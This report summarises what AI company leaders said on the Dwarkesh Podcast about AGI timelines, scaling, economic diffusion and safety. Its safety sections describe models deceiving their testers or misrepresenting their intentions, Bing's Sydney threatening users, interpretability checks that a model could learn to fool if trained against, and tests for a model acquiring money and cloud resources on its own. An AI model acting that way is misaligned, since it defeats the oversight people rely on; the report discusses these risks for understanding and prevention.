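# What the heads of AI companies told the Dwarkesh Podcast about timelines and safety

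## The podcast, its guests and the words they use

The *Dwarkesh Podcast* is an American programme in which Dwarkesh Patel, an independent podcaster, conducts long interviews with scientists, historians and people who build artificial intelligence (AI). Between March 2023 and February 2026, six leading figures from major AI companies gave ten of these interviews, almost sixteen hours in all: Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk. Much of the discussion was about when AI will match humans at mental work, what could go wrong, and whether companies should let anyone download their strongest models.

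The Dwarkesh Podcast is only partly about AI. Its episode list since 2023 includes the geneticist David Reich, the mathematician Terence Tao and the biographer Robert Caro, and the historian Sarah Paine appears on it more often than any head of an AI company.

Busy executives most likely give Patel an hour or two because of his audience. In a progress update, apparently from 2024, he put it in the hundreds of thousands. That is small compared with the audiences of the biggest talk shows, but his listeners are unusual. When the podcast surveyed about 660 of them in June 2024, 15% described themselves as chief executives, 41% as engineers and 25% as researchers, with some overlap. These figures probably make the audience look more impressive than it is, since respondents came to the survey through the social network X and Patel published the results to attract advertisers. Even so, a company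 that competes for engineers and researchers has good reason to want to reach these listeners. An older page for the podcast's sponsors lists Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among the show's admirers.

### The ten interviews

| Guest | Role at the time | Date | Appearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | 27 March 2023 | First | 47 min |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 8 August 2023 | First | 1 h 58 min |
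| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | 28 February 2024 | First | 1 h 1 min |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | 18 April 2024 | First | 1 h 17 min |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | 19 February 2025 | First | 1 h 16 min |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | 29 April 2025 | Second | 1 h 15 min |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | 12 November 2025 | Second, with Dylan Patel as co-host | 1 h 27 min |
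| Ilya Sutskever | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence | 25 November 2025 | Second | 1 h 36 min |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, SpaceX and Tesla; founder of xAI | 5 February 2026 | First | 2 h 49 min |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 13 February 2026 | Second | 2 h 22 min |

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta made the Llama models and xAI makes Grok. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and sells computing power to businesses. Sutskever co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, so he spoke as a senior scientist in 2023 and as the head of a company in 2025. Dylan Patel, the co-host in November 2025, founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry.

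Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, would be obvious guests, but neither appears in any episode from March 2023 to the end of November 2026. No new episode came out in the first days of December. Microsoft AI is the part of Microsoft that builds its own models. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later co-founded the start-up Inflection AI before joining Microsoft in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

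Altman and Suleyman both talk to other interviewers. RocaNews' *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?* counts more than 40 podcast appearances by Altman in three years, on at least 28 different shows. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) interviewed Altman in front of a conference audience in October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Nilay Patel interviewed Suleyman for The Verge's podcast Decoder in September 2026 (*Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*).

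The gap is wider for OpenAI than for Microsoft, which has the Nadella interview. The OpenAI interviews are a 47-minute one with Sutskever from 2023 and one from May 2024 with John Schulman, a co-founder who did not run the company.

After Amodei's second visit, almost no chief executives appeared on the podcast. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia came in April 2026, and the other AI guests were mostly researchers. In November, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen.

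Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed whether AI would accelerate its own progress and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. No head of an AI company has been on the show to respond to such estimates or to discuss the burst of AI results in mathematics later in 2026.

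### The basic terms

Most of the systems discussed are large language models. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try things and rewarding good results. It is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

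Continual learning is the ability to keep learning on the job after training ends. A corrected chatbot may do better for the rest of the session, but it usually loses the lesson when the session ends. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one flawed attempt. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student tries to play from the notes. However good the notes become, nobody learns the instrument, because learning it means blowing, listening and adjusting.

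AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, though each of the six sets a different threshold for it. Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level.

Some people expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because of a possible intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most AI research and each advance speeds up the next. In the November debate, Erdil described one version to Patel. Computing power stays fixed, and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems find ways to get more out of both, which produces still better systems, and the loop runs long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doubts that this is likely soon. The disagreement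 is over how far the loop would run before it stopped.

Diffusion is the slower process by which a technology spreads through firms and the economy after it exists. A person can expect AGI to arrive early but its economic effects to come late.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Introducing the Christiano interview, Patel described the aim as a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it. Matching what people mean is the hard part, since a system can follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and one use would be to check whether alignment has worked. A company releases open weights when it publishes a model's learned parameters, so that anyone can run and alter the model. The speakers often call this "open source", although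 a company can publish the weights and keep its training data and methods secret.

### How the host changed his mind

Patel argues with his guests, and many of his questions come from his own opinions. He published the saxophone essay on 2 June 2025, and the Dwarkesh Podcast released an audio version on 3 July. By then he had spent, by his estimate, more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce the show. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten at these jobs.

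Patel thought the problem was that models, unlike his human editors, do not get better with practice. He wrote that if all AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had said on the podcast that white-collar work should be automated within five years even if progress stalled.

Patel gave dates for this, each with even odds. By 2028, an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing receipts. By 2032, an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, an AI video editor would know after six months what he likes and what works for his audience. He also thought that solving continual learning would have enormous effects, because copies of one model could work in every kind of job and pool what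 they learned. Together they might soon amount to a superintelligence, without further advances in the underlying methods.

Patel raised this idea with Nadella in November 2025 as a threat to Microsoft, asking what would be left for a company without the leading model if one company's model learned every job in the economy. In an essay the next month, he backed away from the most dramatic version. He now expected laboratories to release a partial form of continual learning in 2026 and to need another five to ten years to reach the human level, so no single company would gain a runaway lead. In the same essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he also argued against short timelines. AI companies were paying heavily to train models to use web browsers and Excel, which would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job. If they were not,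 he argued, AGI was not close.

As late as August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, described himself as historically sceptical of recursive self-improvement in the notes to his interview with the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He had expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold it back. He reversed his position on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He defines superintelligence as systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a slightly lower bar than usual.

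AI's progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. In the 2023 interview, he had asked Amodei why models that had read so much could not connect ideas from different fields and discover something. By autumn 2026, AI had settled hundreds of important mathematical questions, and one system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, while mathematicians want understanding, which a proof may do little to provide. He also points to signs that the process has begun. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more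 than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Critics replied that the analogy leaves out the difficulty of choosing what to measure, since a model can learn to score well on a poor measure without becoming more capable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods researchers first developed for school mathematics and simple programming had helped in many other fields. That is a fair precedent, but it does not settle whether such methods will also work for the subtle learning on the job that he had found missing.

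Patel has not withdrawn that complaint. In the same conversation he said that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, can solve Millennium Prize problems but still cannot be his video editor, the job in his 2032 bet. In 2025 he expected human researchers to work on this weakness for years, but he now expects AI researchers to fix it quickly. All ten interviews took place before he changed his view, so the company leaders were talking to a host who admired the models and doubted that AGI was near.

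### Evidence from people with something to sell

A long recorded interview preserves what a person said on a known date and their reasoning, and it lets a well-prepared host press on weak points. Four of the six guests returned after gaps of about nine months (Nadella) to about two years and eight months (Sutskever), long enough for some opinions to change.

The podcast is much weaker evidence of what a leader privately believes or what a company will do. The guests have products to promote, and several episode titles show it. The title of Zuckerberg's first episode names Llama 3, which was then Meta's new model, and the title of Nadella's first mentions a quantum computing breakthrough at Microsoft. Musk owns a rocket company, and the title of his episode is a prediction that space will be the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months. Before Nadella's second interview, Microsoft gave Patel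 and his co-host an exclusive first look at its new Fairwater 2 data center. Forecasts deserve the same caution, because a company that must raise billions of dollars on the promise of powerful AI gains from predicting an early date, while one that sells software to cautious businesses may prefer to predict gradual change.

What the leaders discussed also depended on what Patel asked. He often returned to continual learning because he thought it decisive, and another interviewer might have spent the time on jobs or military use. A leader who never mentions a danger in an hour of conversation may not have been asked about it. This is hardest to judge for Hassabis, because there is only one hour of conversation with him, from February 2024.

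AI companies sponsor some episodes, and the advertisements often include the host's own praise. Google sponsored Sutskever's second interview to promote Gemini 3, and in the episode notes Patel credits the model with finding connections he had not anticipated. SpaceX, which by then owned Grok and the programming tool Cursor, advertised one or the other on at least five episodes between 25 August and 1 October 2026, half a year after Musk's appearance. The Christiano interview and the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil had no AI developer among their main sponsors.

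Patel is also an investor. In May 2026 he disclosed a stake in MatX, a chip start-up whose chief executive was his guest. These ties give him a financial interest in the growth of the industry and in good relations with some of the companies whose leaders he interviews, but they do not show that a sponsor influenced any of his questions.

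## When each leader expects human-level AI

The six leaders forecast different things. One date is for a model that can hold an hour's conversation, another is for a machine that learns the way people do, and a third is for computer code. An early date may therefore reflect an easier milestone. The table lists the main dated forecasts, with time counted from the date of each interview.

| Interview | What would have to happen | Forecast | Falls due |
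|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model passes for a well-educated person in an hour's talk | Two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| Hassabis, February 2024 | "AGI-like systems" exist | Would not be surprised within a decade | By February 2034 |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's Llama research | 12 to 18 months | April to October 2026 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system learns as well as a human, then becomes superhuman | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
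| Musk, February 2026 | Space becomes the cheapest place to put AI | 36 months | February 2029 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" exists | 90% within ten years; a hunch of one to three | By 2036; 2027 to 2029 |

Amodei raised his standard for human-level AI between interviews. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that a model might soon seem like a generally educated human across the board. He distinguished this from the points at which models could threaten human survival, take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. He called those dates "murky", though he suspected that models would pass all the thresholds within a few years.

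By 2026 Amodei was forecasting the "country of geniuses." Anthropic's description of such AI includes intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners and the skill to use any interface people use for digital work. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei called the ten-year forecast a safe bet, with 10% doubt, and put the shorter one at roughly even odds. He attributed about half of that doubt to shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the rest to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

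Sutskever gave Patel no number in 2023, though he later gave a wide range. He said in 2023 that optimists working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He compared language models to a self-driving Tesla, which appears to do everything but still needs to become much more reliable. Hassabis also avoided a precise date. In *Demis Hassabis — Scaling, superhuman AIs, AlphaZero atop LLMs, AlphaFold*, he told Patel that DeepMind's founders had planned a 20-year project in 2010 and that it was on track, which points to about 2030.

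Zuckerberg and Nadella are both skeptical of treating AGI as a single milestone. Zuckerberg sees it as a series of added abilities, including reading human emotion, which he thought rivals neglected. Nadella told Patel in *Satya Nadella* that it is "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce AGI milestones for themselves. His test is whether the world economy grows at 10% a year, although in the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for rich countries.

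The forecast in the title of Musk's episode is about the cost and location of data centers. It implies high demand for computing power but includes no date for AI reaching any particular level of intelligence.

### Whether present methods are enough

Amodei's confidence goes back to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new techniques matter little and that progress comes from more computing power, more and broader data, longer training, a training goal that keeps rewarding further effort, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly. In 2023 he said that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why this worked. Researchers could predict a model's average accuracy at guessing the next word very precisely, but particular skills such as arithmetic sometimes appeared abruptly.

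In 2026 he said that reinforcement learning was following the same pattern. Scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, so each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training. He also expects the skills to broaden, as they did with early language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow set of literary texts, and it performed badly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 began to generalize after training on a wide range of text from the web. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, then moved to programming, and is now spreading to many other tasks.

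Patel answered with his earlier point about the money spent on teaching models to use Excel and web browsers. He linked it loosely to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and added that companies may be scaling the wrong thing.

Amodei granted that it was puzzling that models train on trillions of words, far more than any person ever sees, but he guessed that this would not matter. He suggested that training does part of what evolution did for the human brain, and that a trained model can then take in a million words of new material and adapt to it within a session. He thought these two kinds of learning might be enough for the country of geniuses. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

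His best example was programming, where a model reads a company's code and immediately picks up what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of the necessary knowledge is already in the code. This seriously limits the example, because much of what a video editor learns about an employer's taste has never been written down, so a model would not learn it by reading more.

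Sutskever thinks the gap between human and machine learning is the central problem. Amodei credits him with an early lesson in scaling, that models "just want to learn" and researchers should clear the obstacles out of their way. But in November 2025 Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025. Companies had liked scaling because a bigger model was a low-risk investment. The supply of training text is finite, though, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

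He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. In his example, a second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. He argued that models are like the first student partly because companies design training exercises with published tests in mind. This would explain how a model can excel at hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

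Evolution could account for some of the human advantage. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but with eyesight and coordination that took millions of years to develop. Sutskever answers that people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that humans have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but could not discuss them openly, so outsiders cannot judge how close he is. His company also has an interest in the claim, because its prospects depend on ideas mattering more than size. It had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals.

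His change of mind was smaller than the slogan about a new age suggests. In 2023 he already thought that the current approach would go very far but not quite be the final form of AGI, and he named unreliability as the most likely reason for disappointment. He considered it a fixable fault then, but by 2025 he saw it as a sign that something basic was missing. In the interview he said that current methods would "peter out". He later clarified, as The Decoder (2025) reported, that scaling would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

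He had also changed what he was forecasting. He argued that a human being is not an AGI, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning instead. The system he expects in 5 to 20 years would resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can be sent to learn any job.

In 2024, Hassabis's view fell between the two. He said large models were necessary but probably not sufficient, and he wanted to add the kind of planning and search DeepMind had built for games. He used chess to explain how the parts would work together. A traditional program examines perhaps millions of positions before each move, DeepMind's AlphaZero tens of thousands, and a grandmaster a few hundred. A player with a better internal model of the game needs to search less. He described DeepMind's effort as roughly half scaling and half invention.

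Some of this disagreement is about labels. Hassabis treated planning as an addition to language models, whereas Amodei counts reinforcement learning as one more thing to scale. Sutskever would rather ask whether reinforcement learning is a productive use of computing power. The rest of the disagreement is about whether training on enough different tasks eventually produces a general learner. Amodei expects it to, and Sutskever thinks a new principle is needed.

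### How fast capability becomes economic change

Nadella expects a slow transformation even if AI becomes very capable. Companies have to redesign how they work, as they did when spreadsheets and email replaced faxes and office memos in preparing forecasts. The law also slows adoption, because someone has to accept liability for what an AI system does. He also doubts that cognitive work will run out. If software sorts his email, he can review the three drafts that matter, and if it learns to do that, he expects a third task to appear. He described AI as a "cognitive amplifier" that helps people overcome the limits of their own reasoning. Patel objected that cars did not leave horses with higher-level work. Nadella answered that societies have prized this narrow kind of labor for only about 200 years and could come to value other kinds.

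Amodei expects AI to spread through the economy quickly but not instantly. Anthropic's revenue rose from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. But he said large companies take months longer than start-ups to adopt a tool that any programmer could install at once, because lawyers and security staff must approve it and managers must explain the cost and train perhaps 3,000 developers. In 2023 he made a similar point about "mysterious frictions" that simple economic models leave out.

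Patel suspects that people blame diffusion for what are really weaknesses in the models. He argues that an AI worker should be easier to hire than a human, because it can read a firm's entire message history in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. Yet companies still go to the trouble of hiring people and pay them tens of trillions of dollars a year. Amodei partly agreed. He did not believe that AGI already existed and only lacked customers, and he said that if the country of geniuses had arrived, everyone in Washington would know.

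Patel pressed Amodei to explain why, if he really expected such a system within three years, Anthropic was not buying far more computing power. Patel argued that a true country of geniuses would be worth trillions, and that if existing firms hesitated to use it, the geniuses could start their own.

Amodei replied that a company must commit to data centers a year or two before it uses them. If revenue kept growing tenfold each year, Anthropic would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If it ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power on that assumption, revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt it, and so would the expected growth arriving one year late. He added that the industry as a whole was building at about the pace Patel had in mind. Capacity was growing roughly threefold a year, which would mean about 300 gigawatts and several trillion dollars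 of annual spending by 2029.

Amodei's reply is consistent with his odds, since a company should not stake its survival on a hunch it considers 50% likely, particularly when the date of the revenue is less certain than the date of the technology. But the reply does not fully answer the point about geniuses who need no customers. On that point, he relied on diminishing returns to research spending and on delays such as clinical trials. Patel said that someone who thought the great economic gains were ten years away could hold the same outlook. Amodei disagreed and predicted more firmly that AI companies will earn trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030.

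A year earlier, Patel had similarly pressed Nadella on why Microsoft was spending about $80 billion rather than $800 billion if 10% growth was possible. Nadella also said supply must not run too far ahead of demand. He expected others to overbuild and looked forward to leasing their capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Zuckerberg expected physical constraints to slow AI. In 2024 he told Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters*, that energy would limit companies before money did. A big data center then drew up to about 150 megawatts. Nobody had built one of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant, and permits for new plants and transmission lines could take years. This obstacle was real, but companies were quickly reducing it through heavy spending and urgent work. In November 2025, Patel reported in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing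 for AGI* that Microsoft was building a network of linked sites that included Fairwater 2 and had a planned capacity of more than two gigawatts.

In 2025 Zuckerberg told Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, that he found the argument for an intelligence explosion "pretty compelling" but expected bottlenecks. Meta had once tried to automate experiments on its advertising system. Its staff already had more good ideas than the company could test, because each trial needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or even millions of users. More ideas from AI would help only if they were better than the best human ideas already waiting to be tested.

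### Forecasts that have fallen due

Amodei's 2023 forecast came true, and Patel told him so in 2026. Patel was still dissatisfied because he had assumed that a machine able to pass for an educated person would also automate much white-collar work, though Amodei had warned him at the time that it might not.

The title of Zuckerberg's second episode refers to "most Meta code", but his forecast was narrower. He predicted that by October 2026 AI would write most of the code for Meta's effort to build coding and research agents that improve Llama. He meant agents that can take a goal, run tests and fix problems, not autocomplete. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was right about where the industry was going. Checking the forecast for Meta itself would require figures from its research teams.

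Amodei had predicted elsewhere in 2025 that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. In February 2026 he said this had happened at Anthropic and among many of its customers, but he called the measure a weak test. Writing 90% of the lines is a much smaller advance than doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, which include setting up systems and testing features, and reducing the need for engineers would be a larger advance still. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself.

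Later evidence favors him on that point. In February he estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the effect to compound. METR later found that progress there had doubled in speed, which is a different measure but also suggests a rapid increase.

Mathematics has changed even more. In 2023 Amodei said that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems and made "really dumb mistakes". The results of 2026 support his confidence about work that a computer can check. They also count against Sutskever's comparison of models to an over-drilled student, since a model can't memorize the solution to an open problem.

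They are much weaker evidence about the tasks that Amodei was unsure of. In February, he agreed that the country of geniuses would be able to do the job of Patel's video editor. Anthropic had forecast Nobel-level systems for late 2026 or early 2027. By December, AI had reached that level in mathematics, but no model, including GPT-6, could do the editor's job.

The forecasts of economic growth are harder to score because neither Amodei nor Nadella gave a year for them. Amodei expects AI to bring growth of 10% to 20% a year, and Nadella chose 10% as his test. The American economy is still growing much more slowly than that. Amodei did give a date for his revenue forecast, which is trillions of dollars before 2030, about three years from now.

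## What each leader fears and how they would prevent it

Amodei expects very powerful AI soonest and described its dangers in the most detail. Zuckerberg and Nadella expect slower change and talked mainly about dangers that competition, courts and contracts might handle. Sutskever and Musk doubt that people can control a system far more intelligent than they are, so both focus on what values it would have.

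| Leader | Main danger named | Remedy proposed | Change between appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biological attacks and uncontrollable models; in 2026 also dictatorships armed with AI | Looking inside models; later, transparency laws and limits on chip exports | From alignment research to law and geopolitics |
| Sutskever | The sheer power of superintelligence | Several overlapping checks; later, AI that cares about sentient life | Now sees more value in releasing AI in stages |
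| Hassabis | Models that deceive their testers | Better tests, secure test sites, international rules | One interview |
| Zuckerberg | One untrustworthy group with far stronger AI; fraud and other everyday harm | Wide access and strong defenses | More about AI companions in 2025 |
| Nadella | AI that nobody answers for | Legal liability and human authority | From liability to trust between countries |
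| Musk | AI that its makers teach to lie | Truthful, curious AI | One interview |

### Amodei's warnings in 2023

In the 2023 episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei told Patel that scaling would not necessarily give a model good values. Learning to predict text teaches a model how the world works, but it does not determine what its values should be.

Two other observations were enough to worry him. The first was that companies will eventually build autonomous models so capable that people could not stop one that tried to destroy them. The second was that companies are bad at controlling the models they already have. His example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users earlier that year. He found more elaborate theories about why machines would turn against people unnecessary and not very convincing.

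He was equally worried about misuse, which would become more pressing if alignment succeeded. If a model could take over the world and its makers learned to control it, whoever gave it orders could take over the world too.

Amodei's most specific warning was about biology. A week before the interview, he had told the US Senate that models might make large-scale biological attacks possible within two or three years. Anthropic had spent about six months studying the whole process with specialists. Anyone can look up some steps online, but others depend on knowledge that is scattered across textbooks or unwritten, such as how to tell from a failed experiment that the temperature was too low. The models of 2023 usually failed at these harder steps, and Amodei said that their tendency to make things up was "keeping us safe". But they sometimes succeeded, and each generation did better.

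Patel brought up GPT-2. OpenAI had at first withheld its weights for fear of misuse, a precaution that later looked laughable. Amodei, who had worked on the model, replied that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and wanted to establish a habit of caution. He had since seen many more abilities appear suddenly, but he still said of the biological danger that "it could be 50-50".

That forecast was for some time between August 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic (2025) explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training to make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later, though its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, said the company had no definitive evidence that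 the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

The companies therefore became concerned at about the time Amodei had predicted, but they were acting on suspicion. In February 2026 he said that "the risk has not emerged yet" and that it might emerge later that year. Strong safeguards have since become routine. In November, Anthropic released one model in two versions, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public gets the version with strong protections against biological misuse, and biomedical researchers must apply for the other. Effective safeguards make Amodei's forecast harder to judge, because they would prevent some of the harm it described.

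### Checking whether alignment has worked

Amodei's main hope in 2023 was interpretability. He pointed out that alignment training teaches a model not to reveal dangerous knowledge but does not remove that knowledge, and that nobody knew what the training changed inside the model. A model could also behave well in every test and badly in a new situation. He wanted something like an X-ray that would examine the model without altering it.

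This works only if developers never train a model to produce a reassuring X-ray. If they did, the model could learn to produce one without becoming safer. Looking at the X-ray too often would also make it less reliable, because researchers would gradually favor methods that happened to look good on it.

Patel doubted that small discoveries about a model would explain its overall behavior. Economists could study restaurants, tourism and bakeries in detail and still not know whether a recession was coming. Similarly, researchers might understand how a model does simple arithmetic and still not know whether it would try to kill people.

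Amodei said he hoped to recognize a model's broad features without understanding every detail, much as brain scans can identify psychopaths better than chance. Warning signs would include internal plans that differ from its stated ones, or a lot of computation devoted to manipulation. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether such detection was possible. Beating chance would also be a very low standard for judging a model safe if it could cause a catastrophe.

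He compared alignment to juggling, in which practice gradually makes dropping a ball less likely. He did not expect anyone to solve it all at once, as a mathematician proves a theorem. He declined to put odds on whether the problem was easy, hard or practically impossible, but he gave a substantial probability to a complete disaster that happens in a way nobody anticipated. He would be more pessimistic if he saw evidence that problems reappear elsewhere in a model after developers remove them.

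In the meantime, he wanted companies to test for early signs of independence, such as whether a model could open a cloud-computing account and earn money. Anthropic had discussed such tests with the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. The tests would trigger a warning well before a model could survive on its own, and would become stricter as models approached that level.

### Amodei turns to law and geopolitics

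In the 2026 episode *Dario Amodei*, Patel asked how the world could stay stable with many AI systems, some of them misaligned. Amodei doubted that rival systems would keep one another in check, because attacking may be easier than defending. In the near term, he wanted every company to do "the right alignment work" and use classifiers to detect and block dangerous biological requests. In the longer term, he expected society to need some form of AI monitoring that also protected civil liberties.

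He wanted legislation to start with transparency, so that governments could watch for dangers as they emerged. If there was evidence of a particular threat, he wanted lawmakers to respond quickly and narrowly, for example by requiring classifiers. He opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress had no plan to replace them, but he would accept a single federal standard that overrode them.

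Patel was more worried that bad laws would block AI's benefits. He cited a Tennessee bill that would make it an offense to train AI to provide emotional support. Amodei called the bill "dumb" and said he would loosen some rules, especially those for approving drugs, because AI could soon produce more good treatments than regulators were ready to process.

Most of the last half-hour of Amodei's interview was about China and democracy. He wants to keep advanced chips and data centers out of China, although he would sell it the medicines that AI discovers. One reason is that two countries with powerful AI might each believe they would win a war, whereas nuclear deterrence is stable because each side knows what a war would bring. The other is that an authoritarian government could use AI to control its population so thoroughly that nobody could remove it. He wants democracies to have more bargaining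 power when countries negotiate rules for AI.

Patel objected that trade with China had made more than a billion people better off, even though the country remained authoritarian. Amodei replied that powerful AI would make wealth easy to create, but political freedom and fair distribution would still be hard to achieve, so policy should focus on those two goals. His reply depends on his timeline, because someone who expects AI to bring abundance much later has more reason to take the lost trade seriously.

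Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on AI, complained in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) that the conversation had avoided the central problem, with "essentially no talk about alignment at all". He suspected that Amodei was deliberately vague because any plan that might work would involve trade-offs that opponents could quote against him. He also thought Patel did not seem worried about catastrophe.

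The complaint is slightly exaggerated. Besides the remark about alignment work, Amodei and Patel discussed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave, near the end of the interview. Amodei said that models generalize better from principles than from lists of prohibitions. He wants Claude to follow most instructions but refuse requests to cause serious harm. Patel asked who should choose these principles, given that Anthropic can change the document whenever it likes. Amodei suggested that companies could publish competing constitutions for outsiders to compare, and that the public should have some say. Mowshowitz included both passages in his own notes.

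That discussion was about what alignment should aim for. Amodei did not explain how anyone would know whether it had worked, and he never mentioned interpretability. The 2023 interview had three chapters on alignment, totaling more than half an hour, while the 2026 interview had none. Amodei had a clear chance to return to the subject when Patel asked about misaligned systems, but he spent most of his answer on governance, so Mowshowitz is right on this point.

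### Sutskever on showing people the machine

Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that a single mathematical definition of alignment was unlikely. He wanted several overlapping checks. Developers would use a lot of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaved, and a small, well-understood network would examine the workings of a large one. He said that the more capable a model was, the more confident its makers should be before releasing it. He thought researchers had good ideas for aligning the models of the time, but he warned against underestimating the difficulty of aligning models smarter than people and "capable of misrepresenting their intentions".

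His start-up, Safe Superintelligence, originally planned to go straight for superintelligence, without the distraction of selling products. When Patel asked in 2025 whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He still saw an advantage in avoiding a commercial race that forces companies into difficult compromises. But over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He said that even people who work on AI struggle to imagine a much more powerful system, and that seeing one act is far more persuasive than reading an essay about it.

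This reversal was smaller than it may sound, because he said that even the direct route would have included a gradual release. The open question was what the company should release first. He also hedged about whether his new view would change the company's plans. Patel made a more practical argument for early release, saying that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them. That argument is weaker for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

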